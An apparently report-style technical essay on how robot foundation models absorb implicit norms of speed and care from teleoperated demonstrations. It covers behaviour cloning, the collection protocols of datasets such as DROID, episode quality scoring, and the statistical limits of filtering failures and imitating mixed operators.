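# Teleoperated demonstrations as the implicit value specification of robot policies

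## How robot policies learn from teleoperated demonstrations

Robot foundation models are neural networks that control many kinds of robot across many tasks, and they learn to move mainly by imitating people. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control, sensors record the motion, and training makes the network reproduce it. An instruction such as "put the glass on the shelf" specifies which object goes where, but not how fast the arm swings, how tightly the gripper closes, how far the glass stays from nearby plates, or how softly it lands. After imitation training, the way the robot does these things comes largely from what the operators happened to do when they put glasses on shelves.

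In teleoperation, a person steers a robot, for example with a hand-held controller or by moving a copy of the robot's arm that the real arm follows. A demonstration, or episode, is one recorded attempt at a task. It contains camera images, the robot's joint positions, the actions the robot took and usually an instruction in words. A policy is the trained model that turns the robot's observations and an instruction into actions.

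Most of the policies relevant to this report are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to RT-2, a model from 2023. A current example, π0.7 from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, joins a vision-language model of four billion parameters to a smaller network, the "action expert", which produces the movements (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

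Web data and robot data seem to contribute different things. Kadam and Parsa report that when the developers of π0.5, an earlier model in the same line, removed ingredients from its training one at a time, the web data helped mainly with objects that the robot data lacked, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. Roughly, the web data helps the robot recognize a glass, and the robot data teaches it how to carry one.

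### The training objective

The standard method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the demonstrated action as the right answer. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, \mathcal{C}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\theta$ the parameters of the policy $\pi$, $a_{t:t+H}$ the recorded actions over the next $H$ steps, and $o_{t-T:t}$ the recent observations. $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the context, which in a conventional VLA is just the instruction. Training seeks the parameters that maximize the log-probability the policy gives to the operator's next actions, averaged over the recorded moments, given the robot's observations and the instruction. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give an equivalent loss for single actions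 and say that most VLAs train on it.

The formula has no term for a broken glass, a person standing near the shelf, or even whether the glass ended up on the shelf. Success affects training through the choice of episodes, since developers mostly train on good ones.

Suppose that, in situations that look the same to the robot, operators lowered the glass slowly in 70 of 100 episodes and quickly in the other 30. If the policy lowers it slowly with probability $p$, the objective is $0.7 \log p + 0.3 \log(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.7$. An ideal imitator would therefore lower the glass quickly 30% of the time. Training does not favor the gentler way, because nothing in the data marks either way as better. Real policies only approximate this ideal, and how closely they do so has to be measured.

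### Action chunks and flow matching

Policies for handling objects usually predict an action chunk, a short run of future actions, rather than a single step. Kadam and Parsa credit the idea to ACT, a 2023 method for low-cost two-armed robots, and call chunking standard in recent VLAs for manipulation. Its main benefit is less compounding error. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes how a small slip puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike the training data, where a bigger slip is more likely, and so on until the task fails. This problem is much smaller for a chat model that produces a fixed piece of text, because its mistakes don't rearrange a physical scene that it must then deal with.

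π0.7 predicts 50 steps and executes 15 or 25 of them before it predicts again. Most of the robots in its tests run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement and the robot carries out the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of it. This is also where pace comes in. When the actions are target positions, speed is simply the distance from each target to the next: targets 4 millimetres apart at 50 steps a second move the hand at 20 centimetres a second. A conventional VLA has no separate speed control, so a policy that reproduces the targets at the same rate reproduces the pace along with them. Force is harder to trace. The observations that Ai and colleagues list are camera images and joint positions, which means that the firmness of a grip reaches the policy only indirectly.

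Frontier systems now mostly use flow matching to generate the chunks. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise towards the recorded motion. At run time, the network starts from pure noise and follows those directions in a few steps (five in π0.7) to produce a chunk the robot can execute. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so the policy can lower the glass either slowly or quickly. A network trained to output a single guess under squared error would average the two, giving a middling speed that perhaps no operator used. Flow matching optimises an approximate lower bound on the log-probability rather than the exact value, but the target is the same recorded motion.

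### How this differs from preference tuning

Chat models usually get much of their manner from preference tuning. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Behaviour cloning involves no comparison and trains the policy to reproduce whatever action was recorded.

A rater comparing answers can prefer one that she could never have written, but an operator can only demonstrate motions that she can produce through the remote control. If the equipment makes her hesitant or clumsy, the policy is trained to imitate that too. A comparison also includes a rejected option, so it carries information about what is worse. A thousand demonstrations of gentle placement leave out rough placement without marking it as wrong.

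The contrast between chat models and robot policies is only partial. Chat models also go through a stage of behaviour cloning, on example answers that people write, and preference tuning has been used in robotics. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) cites work that used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning, to improve a VLA's pick-and-place skills. But Kadam and Parsa give supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default way to adapt a VLA, and for most policies training stops there.

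A policy's implicit value specification is the standard of conduct it acquires from its data without anyone having stated it. "Value" here covers things like how much time a softer landing is worth, and doesn't require the robot to hold any view on the subject. A safety specification, by contrast, is an explicit and checkable rule about how a task may be done, such as a speed limit near people. Anyone who trains robots by imitation faces two questions. What norms of speed, care and risk do the demonstrations carry into the policy? If those norms are bad, can developers reliably change them by changing the data?

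### What training recipes look like in 2026

Both questions lose much of their interest if robots have stopped learning mainly from demonstrations. They haven't, though the recipes have become more mixed.

Demonstration datasets have grown. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0 (2024) learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and LingBot-VLA (January 2026) from about 20,000 hours of teleoperation on nine types of two-armed robot. Amin and colleagues report "tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations" for the pretraining of π∗0.6. Smaller developers work in a similar way. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announces a service for fine-tuning the company's models, describes a common routine among partner firms whose robots load trucks, cook or pack goods. The firms collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to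 demonstrate next. Physical Intelligence sells this routine, so its account is not a neutral survey of the industry, but it does describe commercial practice as of October 2026.

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying things and receiving a reward, is the most serious challenge to the premise. Amin and colleagues note that imitation can at best match its demonstrations, and they designed their method, Recap, to exceed that limit. They pretrain the policy on demonstrations, fine-tune it on further demonstrations of a particular task, and then have the robot attempt the task by itself. Each attempt gets a label for its outcome, and an expert operator may take over partway through to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. An action that improves on this estimate counts as better than expected. The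 policy trains on all the data, with a marker that separates the better actions from the rest, and at run time the developers set the marker to "better".

On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. So part of the pace of π∗0.6 now comes from a reward for finishing, and finishing soon, rather than from its operators. That reward is an explicit specification, but it leaves a lot out. For example, it has no separate term for setting the cup down gently. The policy has to learn gentleness from the demonstrations, or from tasks that can't succeed without it (a crushed box presumably counts as a failure).

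The mathematics of Recap also ties the policy to its data. The improved policy reweights the existing behaviour, raising the probability of actions that tend to do better than expected, so an action with zero probability in the original behaviour still has zero probability afterwards. Repeated rounds can move the policy further from the human demonstrations it started with, because each round adds the robot's own attempts to the data.

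Other work with reinforcement learning follows a similar pattern. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), a method for improving VLAs with relatively few trials, a base model that isn't yet good enough first imitates human demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time. It then learns by trial and error, with an operator ready to take over by teleoperation. Operators also step in after deployment. Physical Intelligence and a partner company describe warehouse robots that pack real orders, where people intervene when the model has trouble and the interventions become data for the next version. These corrections are useful because, unlike ordinary demonstrations, they cover the situations that the policy itself gets into. But they depend on someone noticing the problem in time, and a dropped parcel is easier to notice than a slightly rough grip.

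Software can replace the operator for part of a demonstration, and its motions may still resemble teleoperation. *TANDEM* (2026) uses a motion planner, a program that computes movements from a model of the scene, for routine picking and placing, and leaves the harder stages to a person. Its VLA had learned entirely from teleoperation before fine-tuning, and planned motions might differ enough from human ones to be less useful to it. The researchers therefore used example trajectories from the pretraining data to make the planner's motions resemble teleoperation.

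π0.7 has the broadest mixture for which a developer has published details. Ai and colleagues combine demonstrations on many robots with episodes that earlier policies produced during testing, human corrections, open-source robot datasets, video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, and web data. Some of this material is poor, so they attach labels for how well and how fast each episode went. When they trained a version without the earlier policies' test episodes, it did worse on every task in the comparison, most clearly in successes per hour. Those episodes include attempts by π∗0.6 during its reinforcement learning. A pace that one robot acquired through reward can thus pass to another by plain imitation. The objective is still the formula above, and what has changed is whose behaviour sits in $\mathcal{D}$.

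Policies trained on human video also learn from people who aren't teleoperators. Kadam and Parsa report that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 added 20,000 hours of such video to a model line that already had more than 10,000 hours of robot data. NVIDIA documents the recent versions only in release notes, so outsiders can't check them as they could a paper. A person who handles a glass with her own fingers can feel it, and she probably moves differently from someone controlling a robot remotely. Human video also carries norms of conduct, but they differ from those in teleoperated demonstrations.

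Teleoperators still supply most of the robot motion in pretraining, the demonstrations for new tasks and the corrections afterwards, but their influence has limits. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had collected no laundry data. On the smaller robot in the training data, operators often tilted the gripper and pressed the cloth against the table. On the large arms, the policy grasped from straight above, which suited them better. It succeeded 80% of the time, against 80.6% for ten experienced operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. The policy therefore did more than replay its demonstrations. Its grasp changed because the old one suited the new arms badly, but a needlessly hard grip or a hurried descent may fold the shirt just as well, in which case nothing in the task would correct the habit.

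## How demonstrations are collected and what counts as a good one

A robot policy that grips needlessly hard learned to do so from an operator who gripped that way. She may have done so from habit, or because she couldn't tell through the remote control how hard she was squeezing. Following one demonstration from the operator's hands to the training set helps show where such norms come from.

The DROID dataset is a convenient case because its makers published their guides for collectors and the raw recordings as well as a paper. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024) reports about 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours of robot motion. Fifty collectors at 13 institutions, mostly universities, recorded them over 12 months in 564 scenes, from office desks to home kitchens. Every site used the same robot arm, cameras and controller. An average episode lasts about 17 seconds.

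### Operators and their equipment

DROID's operators came largely from the research community. The Montreal group, for example, recruited students from the AI institute Mila and from Université de Montréal, according to Mila's *DROID* project page. Khazatsky and colleagues list the data collectors as coauthors, and the first author also collected data, so authorship was one of the rewards for collecting. The paper gives no pay rates or quotas, though a collector typically recorded up to 100 episodes in a scene before moving on.

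As documented, operator training was informal. DROID's guide for collectors, *Collecting Data*, describes an optional practice mode that saves no data. The guide sets no minimum amount of practice and no test to pass before the first saved episode, so each lab or operator decided how skilled an operator had to be.

Commercial operators may work under different terms. An operator paid a fixed sum per accepted episode would have a reason to hurry that a co-author lacks, so the pace of demonstrations in DROID is weak evidence about the pace in a company's private data.

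In the setup described in DROID's *Teleoperating the Robot*, the operator holds one controller from a Meta Quest 2 virtual-reality headset. Cameras on the headset track the controller, and the software applies each change in its position and angle to the robot's gripper. A front trigger opens and closes the gripper. The arm follows only while the operator holds a second trigger on the side, so letting go stops the arm. The system records 15 times a second.

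This arrangement passes the operator's hand speed on to the robot, presumably within limits set by the control software. It also produces pauses unrelated to the task. An operator who runs out of reach can release the side trigger, which stops the arm while she brings her hand back before continuing.

Neither the paper nor the guides describe any way of returning contact forces to the operator's hand, so she has to judge by eye whether the gripper has closed far enough. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, a Siemens paper (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026), reports from earlier studies of remote operation that novices generally move more slowly than experts, make more errors and produce less stable demonstrations. Poor depth perception and awkward camera views add to these problems, leading to wobbling corrections, missed grasps and stalls. Studies of remote robotics in space also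 link delayed or incomplete visual feedback to worse manipulation.

Delay was probably a minor problem for DROID, although Khazatsky and colleagues give no figure for it. The operators worked close enough to the robot that the paper lists "teleoperator in camera view" as a common mistake. Poor depth cues are harder to rule out. An operator may approach a cup slowly because they can't tell how far away it is, and on the recording this may look like care. The norm of approaching slowly would then come from the equipment rather than from anyone's choice.

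### Instructions to DROID's collectors

Collectors began each session by moving the robot to a new scene. The project encouraged them to pick places with several interesting tasks, many objects and, in the paper's words, "a healthy amount of clutter". They set up and calibrated the cameras, then entered every task the scene allowed, either from a list or in their own words. Before each episode, the software picked one of these tasks at random and prompted the collector to do it. From time to time, it also prompted them to change the scene, such as by moving the robot's base, altering the lighting or adding an object.

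The prompts were random because collectors choosing for themselves might have favored easy tasks and nearby objects. The guide let collectors ask for a different task "if it's necessary", but they were expected to use their best judgment and stick to the requests as far as possible. With ten tasks on the list, each would come up about ten times in a scene before the robot moved on. The project's designers chose this variety even though an operator who repeated one task for a week would probably have become smoother at it, because the data would then have covered far fewer situations.

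Khazatsky and colleagues state that the protocol aims to prevent common recording mistakes, encourage diverse data, and let collectors choose scenes and tasks creatively. None of these aims concerns how the robot should move, and neither the paper nor the guide has a rule on speed or gentleness. The closest thing to an instruction about care is a request to finish with nothing in the gripper, because the robot drops whatever it is holding when it resets.

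The paper also gives little guidance on safety. It acknowledges that taking robots out of the lab poses "logistical and safety challenges", but it sets out no rules for protecting operators or bystanders, such as a minimum distance or a speed limit near people. Individual labs may well have given spoken instructions or had their own safety rules, but the published protocol left operators to decide how fast and how carefully to move.

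Dobb-E's *Using the Stick to Collect Data* gives similar advice to people who record demonstrations with a hand-held tool rather than by teleoperation. Its tips include collecting 20 to 25 demonstrations per task and environment, making each one different, ideally by varying the starting point, and keeping the relevant objects in view. As in DROID, the advice is about giving the policy enough variety to learn from. A collector can vary the starting point and still always move gently, but one who hears only "make each one different" might vary her speed too.

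### Marking success

When an episode ends, the collector marks whether it succeeded. Khazatsky and colleagues describe no second reviewer, so the person who performed the task also judged it. Collectors labeled about 16,000 episodes "not successful", roughly 17% of everything recorded. The project released these episodes but left them out of its headline count of 76,000 and its own training runs.

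The paper defines success for the six tasks used to test the trained policies, but not for the collected episodes. The test criteria mostly describe the final state of the objects: a bag of chips must be on the plate, an apple must be in the pot with the lid on, and a drawer must be closed with an eraser inside. A robot that dropped the chips onto the plate from a height would pass. If collectors applied the same sort of standard, a reckless episode that happened to end well would count as a good demonstration.

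The researchers had the impression that policies trained partly on DROID moved more smoothly and precisely than the alternatives, but they gave no figures for smoothness. They did measure success rates, with ten rollouts for each combination of task, setting and method. The policies trained partly on DROID beat the next best option by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and 17 in altered ones.

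NVIDIA's *DROID* (2026), a later version of the data, converts the raw recordings to a newer format and puts successes and failures in separate folders, which makes the failures easier to examine. It has 57,639 successes and 14,268 failures, and NVIDIA notes that these totals differ from the paper's. Based on its frame counts, successful episodes last 21.6 seconds on average and failed ones 17.4. Collectors may often have given up once something went wrong, in which case many failed episodes would show the mistake but no recovery.

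Most of the failures also appear to lack instructions of their own. The successes have 53,086 distinct task entries, nearly one per episode, while the failures share 52. Without their own instructions, these episodes are hard to use for training a policy that takes instructions, even if a developer wants the policy to learn from mistakes.

### Annotation and release

After collecting the DROID episodes, the project sent them to crowd workers, who wrote instructions to match what the robot had done. The operator therefore usually hadn't heard the instruction attached to an episode. For variety, an episode could get up to three instructions from different workers.

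This step sets the boundary between the task and the manner of doing it. Workers might write "put the cup in the sink" both for a cup lowered into the sink and for one dropped from ten centimetres up. The policy would then be trained on both motions as responses to the same instruction. If the label for the first motion had been "lower the cup gently into the sink", the policy could have connected those words with the gentler motion. Nothing in the paper suggests that the project asked workers for this kind of detail.

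The released files show more about how a demonstration was performed than the labels do. DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* describes a version ready for training and a larger raw version. The training version records the gripper's position at every step, so a developer can calculate how fast the robot moved. Its only evaluative entry is a reward, which equals 1 on the last step of a demonstration and doesn't rate the quality of the motion. To compare a hasty operator with a patient one, a developer would have to return to the raw version, which keeps an ID for each collector. The training version has only file paths that lead back to the original recording. Most information about force is missing even from NVIDIA's version, which adds motor torques for the arm but records only positions and commands for the gripper.

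### Pooling datasets with different rules

Developers who want more data than one project can collect often combine datasets from many labs, which also combines those labs' norms. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known public pool, which a collaboration of 21 institutions assembled from 60 existing datasets from 34 labs. It contains more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. The pool has no common protocol because each lab had already decided for itself who would operate the robot, which tasks to record and when an attempt was good enough to keep.

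Some of the recordings probably had no human operator. Khazatsky and colleagues compare earlier datasets, most of which are in the pool, and several contain scripted motion. BridgeData V2 is 85% human teleoperation and 15% scripted, and RoboSet is 70% scripted. A few collection efforts also contributed far more trajectories than the rest. O'Neill and colleagues note that because of these large datasets, the xArm and one of Google's robots account for the most trajectories. They also note that most of the skills are variants of picking up and placing objects.

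Pooling datasets also changes what a recorded speed means. To train one model on many robots, O'Neill and colleagues converted the actions to a common format of seven numbers that describe the gripper's movement and opening. They rescaled each dataset's numbers separately and did not align the coordinate frames. Some labs had recorded positions and others velocities, and the researchers kept this difference. They point out that the same seven numbers may therefore produce very different motions on different robots.

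Suppose one lab's robot moved at up to 10 centimetres a second and another's at up to 50, and rescaling maps both ranges onto the same interval. An output at half the maximum then means 5 centimetres a second on the first robot and 25 on the second. The model learns what counts as fast within each dataset, but it has no common scale for learning that one lab was more cautious than the other.

Later users had to decide which parts of the pool to use and how often to sample each. O'Neill and colleagues themselves trained on data from nine robot arms. When Khazatsky and colleagues compared the pool with DROID, they used a selection already made by the developers of Octo, an open-source robot policy, because it had worked well before. They also removed Language Table, a dataset that made up 5% of Octo's mixture, which left about 400,000 trajectories. They removed it because its scenes and tasks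 were repetitive and its size strained their training infrastructure. Their stated reasons for these choices did not concern how the robots behaved.

How heavily demonstrations are weighted in training can matter more than which ones are selected. For each test task, Khazatsky and colleagues collected between 50 and 150 fresh demonstrations, and drew half of every training batch from these and half from the large dataset. The chips task had 50 fresh demonstrations, while DROID supplied 40,000 episodes. If the episodes are of similar length, training uses each fresh one about 800 times as often as each DROID episode. With the Open X-Embodiment selection in place of DROID, the ratio is about 8,000. The person who records the 50 fresh episodes therefore has far more influence per episode on how the robot performs the task than anyone who contributed to the large dataset.

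### Scoring a demonstration's quality

Task success alone is a crude filter for demonstrations. Narayanan and colleagues cite evidence that jerky or inconsistent demonstrations, and those close to the limits of the robot's joints, can make the trained policy worse even when the task succeeded. To address this, their system scores each episode as soon as it ends and gives the operator feedback on what to change.

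In one part of the system, a vision-language model processes the video in short segments. It estimates which stage of the task the robot has reached by comparing the video with captioned images from an expert's demonstration, and it flags signs of trouble such as lost progress. The other part combines four measures calculated from the robot's own signals into a weighted score out of 10.

| Measure | What it captures | What lowers the score |
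|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Share of time that commands are near their minimum or maximum | Working at the edge of the robot's range |
| Smoothness | Total jerk, adjusted for duration and top speed | Abrupt or wobbling motion |
| Gripper chatter | Openings and closings per second | Repeated attempts to grasp |
| Stalling | Share of time with almost no commanded motion | Pausing |

The formula for smoothness deserves a closer look, because it sounds like a measure of gentle handling. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. For an episode of duration $T$, top speed $v_{\max}$ and joint positions $x(t)$, the measure is

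$$\log\left(\frac{T^3}{v_{\max}^2}\int_0^T \lVert \dddot{x}(t)\rVert^2\,dt\right)$$

and a higher value means a jerkier motion. Now play the same motion at $k$ times the speed. The duration falls to $T/k$, so $T^3$ shrinks by a factor of $k^3$. The top speed rises by $k$, which divides the result by another $k^2$. Jerk rises by $k^3$ and its square by $k^6$, but the integral covers a period $k$ times shorter, so it grows by $k^5$. The factors cancel exactly. An operator who swings a glass across the table in one second gets the same smoothness value as one who takes four seconds over the same path, provided that the motions have the same shape.

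This is useful for comparing episodes of different lengths, but it means that the measure doesn't favor fast or slow episodes, and duration isn't one of the other three measures. The stalling measure is less neutral about pace, because it counts a pause to check the clearance before reaching past a glass the same as a pause from confusion. Narayanan and colleagues reduce this problem by setting the thresholds for each task from expert demonstrations, so a pause that the experts also make may not trigger a warning. The experts' habits, including how cautious they are, then become the standard.

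The score has no term for grip force, how hard an object lands, or how close the arm comes to things it shouldn't touch. The vision-language model might detect a cup that the robot has knocked over, since the scene would no longer match the expected one, but it probably wouldn't flag a near miss. Other tools appear to use similar criteria. Narayanan and colleagues describe one from Hugging Face, which hosts many public robot datasets. It checks image clarity, motion artifacts, the robot's health and idle time.

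Consistency, another common criterion, also doesn't favor careful demonstrations over careless ones. The earlier mix of slow and quick glass placements would gain as much consistency if every operator sped up as if every operator slowed down.

### Testing feedback and automated review

Narayanan and colleagues first compared their system with an expert reviewer on 100 episodes in which a humanoid robot put an object in a box. The expert counted 28 failures. The system caught 24 of these and wrongly flagged two successes as failures. It took 43 seconds per episode, compared with 15 for the expert, but starting the analysis during the episode cut the operator's wait to about 20 seconds.

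They then tested the feedback in a study of three novices. On a task that involved passing an object from one robot hand to the other, the operator who received feedback averaged 1.4 major errors per episode, and the two who didn't averaged 2.0 and 2.9. The operator with feedback took 51 seconds per episode, slower than one of the other two. Three people are too few to separate the effect of feedback from differences in talent, and the researchers call the study exploratory. The evaluation is also partly circular, since the quality score comes from the system under test and the study defines success as three errors or fewer. Nobody trained a policy on the resulting demonstrations, so it is unknown whether higher scores produce better robots.

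Still, the study shows how feedback to operators can deliberately introduce a norm of conduct into the data. After some failed handovers, the system advised operators to grasp the object at its extreme edge, to leave room for the other hand. An operator who follows this advice changes how the robot holds things in every later episode. The advice was meant to make handovers succeed, but a developer could presumably use the same kind of feedback to ask operators to set objects down more gently.

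Software can also decide whether to accept an episode. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system for this, starting from the premise that robotics teams still depend on local tools, scripts and expert memory to choose training data. If so, much of what counts as a good demonstration has never been written down. In RoboLineage, every task has a "task contract" that sets out its stages, success criteria and admission rules. AI agents review each recorded run against the contract and pass uncertain cases to a person. The system records why it admitted or rejected each run and which policies were later trained on it.

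In a test on 500 runs across 25 tasks, the system's decisions matched the consensus of experts 96.4% of the time, close to the 98% agreement between human reviewers. It admitted about four of the 194 runs that the experts had rejected, while a vision-language model that only watched the video admitted about 31. These figures measure only how closely the software reproduces the experts' standard. A developer who cared about gentle placement could add a limit on landing speed to the contract, and the system would then record whether each admitted episode had met it. A limit on grip force would be harder to enforce, because the evidence in these tests came mainly from cameras and the robot's own state.

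## What imitation does and does not learn about the operator's values

A training set usually contains the work of several operators, who won't all handle objects the same way. Suppose a developer has 100 episodes in which operators carry a full glass one metre across a table. In 80 of them the glass moves at 0.10 metres a second and spills 1% of the time. In the other 20 it moves at 0.50 metres a second and spills 10% of the time. All the episodes have the same instruction, and the speed can't be predicted from the robot's initial observations. These numbers are invented, and real operators would not divide so neatly into two groups.

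### Averaging and reproducing a mixture

A network that must give a single answer under squared error will settle on the speed $v$ that minimizes

$$0.8\,(v-0.10)^2 + 0.2\,(v-0.50)^2$$

The minimum is the weighted average, 0.18 metres a second. No operator carried the glass at that speed, so the data don't show how often it would spill. If the risk rose linearly between the two known speeds, it would be 2.8%, the same as for the operators as a group. If the risk climbed steeply only at high speeds, the average speed would be safer than the operators were as a group. Averaging is riskier with directions. When half the operators pass a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the vase.

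A policy that models the full distribution, as flow matching aims to do, would carry the glass fast in 20% of runs and slowly in the rest. It would spill in 2.8% of runs (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%).

The 20% figure holds only if every episode counts equally. Much training software draws moments at random from all the recordings, which gives long episodes more weight. A slow carry lasts ten seconds and a fast one lasts two, so the fast episodes would supply 40 of every 840 seconds, or about 5% of the training samples. The squared-error answer would then drop from 0.18 to about 0.12 metres a second. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using recordings of people teleoperating a simulated robot. When half the demonstrations came from inexperienced operators, whose episodes were longer, the default sampler drew 66% of its training sequences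 from them. A default setting can therefore favor slower operators without anyone deciding that slower is better.

### Deleting the failures

The obvious remedy is to delete every episode that ended in a spill. On average this removes 0.8 slow episodes and 2 fast ones.

| Training data | Slow episodes | Fast episodes | Fast share | Expected spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 80 | 20 | 20% | 2.8% |
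| Failures deleted | 79.2 | 18 | 18.5% | 2.7% |

A policy that perfectly imitates the remaining data will still spill almost as often as before, even though the data now contain no spills. Nine out of ten fast carries end without a spill and stay in the training set. Deleting failures therefore multiplies the ratio of fast to slow episodes by only 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The developer could then run the policy, delete its spills, train again on the rest, and repeat. Even with perfect imitation each time, it would take 17 rounds of deletion to bring the fast share below 5%.

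The filter does even less to prevent rare accidents, which may matter most. If fast handling injured someone once in a thousand episodes and slow handling never did, deleting the failures would reduce the share of fast episodes from 20% to 19.98%.

A policy can learn bad habits that never cause a recorded failure. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned from varied demonstrations to hand over a knife both handle-first and blade-first. Both ways complete the handover, so a filter on task success would keep all the blade-first episodes. The paper therefore counts a rollout as successful only if the robot completes the task in an acceptable way.

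### What trained policies do with mixed demonstrations

Real policies often fail to reproduce a mixture. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Diffusion Policy, a popular method that turns noise into action chunks much as flow matching does, on tasks with two equally good solutions that had about equal weight in training. On three simulated tasks, a trained policy used the same solution in 96% to 98% of runs on average. In one of these tasks, the robot can turn a T-shaped block clockwise or anticlockwise. Eight of the ten policies trained on it only ever pushed in one direction, and the direction depended on the random seed used in training. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the policy used the same hand in every run.

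Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to how training pairs actions with noise. The initial noise should determine which of the two solutions the network produces, but it had only a weak effect on the trained network's output. An exact calculation from the same demonstrations, without a trained network, produced both solutions about equally often. Changing how training pairs noise with actions also restored much of the balance.

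With the glass, a policy might therefore move slowly nearly every time or, with worse luck, fast nearly every time. Slow movement seems more likely because it appears in 80% of the episodes, but Zhang and colleagues used nearly balanced data, so their results don't show whether it is. If the outcome can depend on the random seed, two policies trained on identical demonstrations could learn different standards of conduct.

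Sparse data may be another cause. A robot almost never sees exactly the same images twice, so each recorded observation comes with just one action. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues studied this in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), using an artificial task with four valid kinds of action. With 1,000 training pairs and one action per observation, the policy memorized that action and ignored the other three kinds. When the same 1,000 pairs covered only ten observations, with 100 actions for each, the policy used all four kinds evenly. With 100,000 pairs, one action per observation was enough.

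Chew Chia and colleagues point out that ordinary demonstrations fit both an operator who varies her behaviour and one whose choice depends sharply on small details of the scene. A policy that learned the second pattern might always carry the glass fast from some positions and always slowly from others. Across many kitchens, it could still move fast about 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested each task from a controlled configuration, which would not reveal this kind of variation.

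The choice between averaging and modelling the distribution may also matter less than the glass example suggests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow-based policies with squared-error policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks and found about equal results on most. They also checked whether the flow policies produced distinct alternative actions where these were expected, such as just before a tool goes into place, where the operators had paused for varying lengths of time. The policies' actions formed a single cluster. Replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered scores on three tasks by only two to four percentage points.

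Mixing operators still makes training less effective. On a simulated task of placing a nut on a rod, Guo and colleagues found that an equal mix of experienced and inexperienced operators required 13% more demonstrations than the value of each group's data on its own would predict. With 100 demonstrations and a generous time limit, policies trained on the mix succeeded 47% of the time, against 52% for policies trained only on the inexperienced operators. The inexperienced operators and the policies trained on them were slower, but those policies may have succeeded more often because the inexperienced operators agreed more with each other than with the experts. The experiment didn't isolate the cause.

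### Compounding error

Imperfect imitation also takes the robot into situations that no operator recorded, because small slips lead to bigger ones.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical analysis. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the policy chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encounters. In the worst case, one wrong action puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation, and it then errs at every remaining step. A mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and affect up to $T$ steps, so the policy's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about $T^2\epsilon$, if the loss at each step is at most 1.

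A slow ten-second carry at 50 steps a second has 500 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000 steps, the robot would make an average of 0.05 mistakes per carry if mistakes didn't compound. The quadratic bound, which accounts for compounding, allows an average of up to 25.

As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the simplest form of the bound assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, that every action is either right or wrong, and that the type of network can represent the expert. The bound compares the policy only with the expert, who may be far from ideal. It can't be improved without further assumptions, since Ross and Bagnell constructed a three-state problem in which the total error grows quadratically.

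Foster and colleagues then show that the choice of loss affects how fast the shortfall grows with the length of the task. If training maximizes the log-probability of the expert's actions and the same policy applies at every step, it grows only linearly. This is reassuring because standard behaviour cloning uses that objective. But the result applies to an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless the task lets the robot recover from a bad action. A policy trained on pooled data in effect has one expert who sometimes carries glasses fast and sometimes slowly, so disagreement between operators may make compounding error harder to avoid.

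Robot actions such as speeds are continuous, so a policy will never match an expert's 0.10 metres a second exactly, though it can choose exactly the right word or chess move. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, if the expert and the policy are both smooth and deterministic. In one of their simulations, giving no commands eventually worked better than any learned policy. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the problem can be reduced by using expert data that cover a wider range of situations. Action chunks and diffusion policies also helped in their experiments.

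The best-known remedy is DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), in which the policy acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action. Without such labels, or recorded recoveries, the data don't show how to behave in situations the original demonstrations don't cover. For example, careful operators may never have let a glass hang over the edge of the table, so no episode shows whether the robot should slow down, put the glass down or carry on.

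A robot will still act when its input is unlike anything in the demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup and then gave it unfamiliar inputs, including pictures of a cat and a dog. The policy replayed action sequences from the training data almost exactly. With unfamiliar images, it tended to repeat one or two of these sequences, whether or not they made sense.

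### Why behaviour underdetermines values

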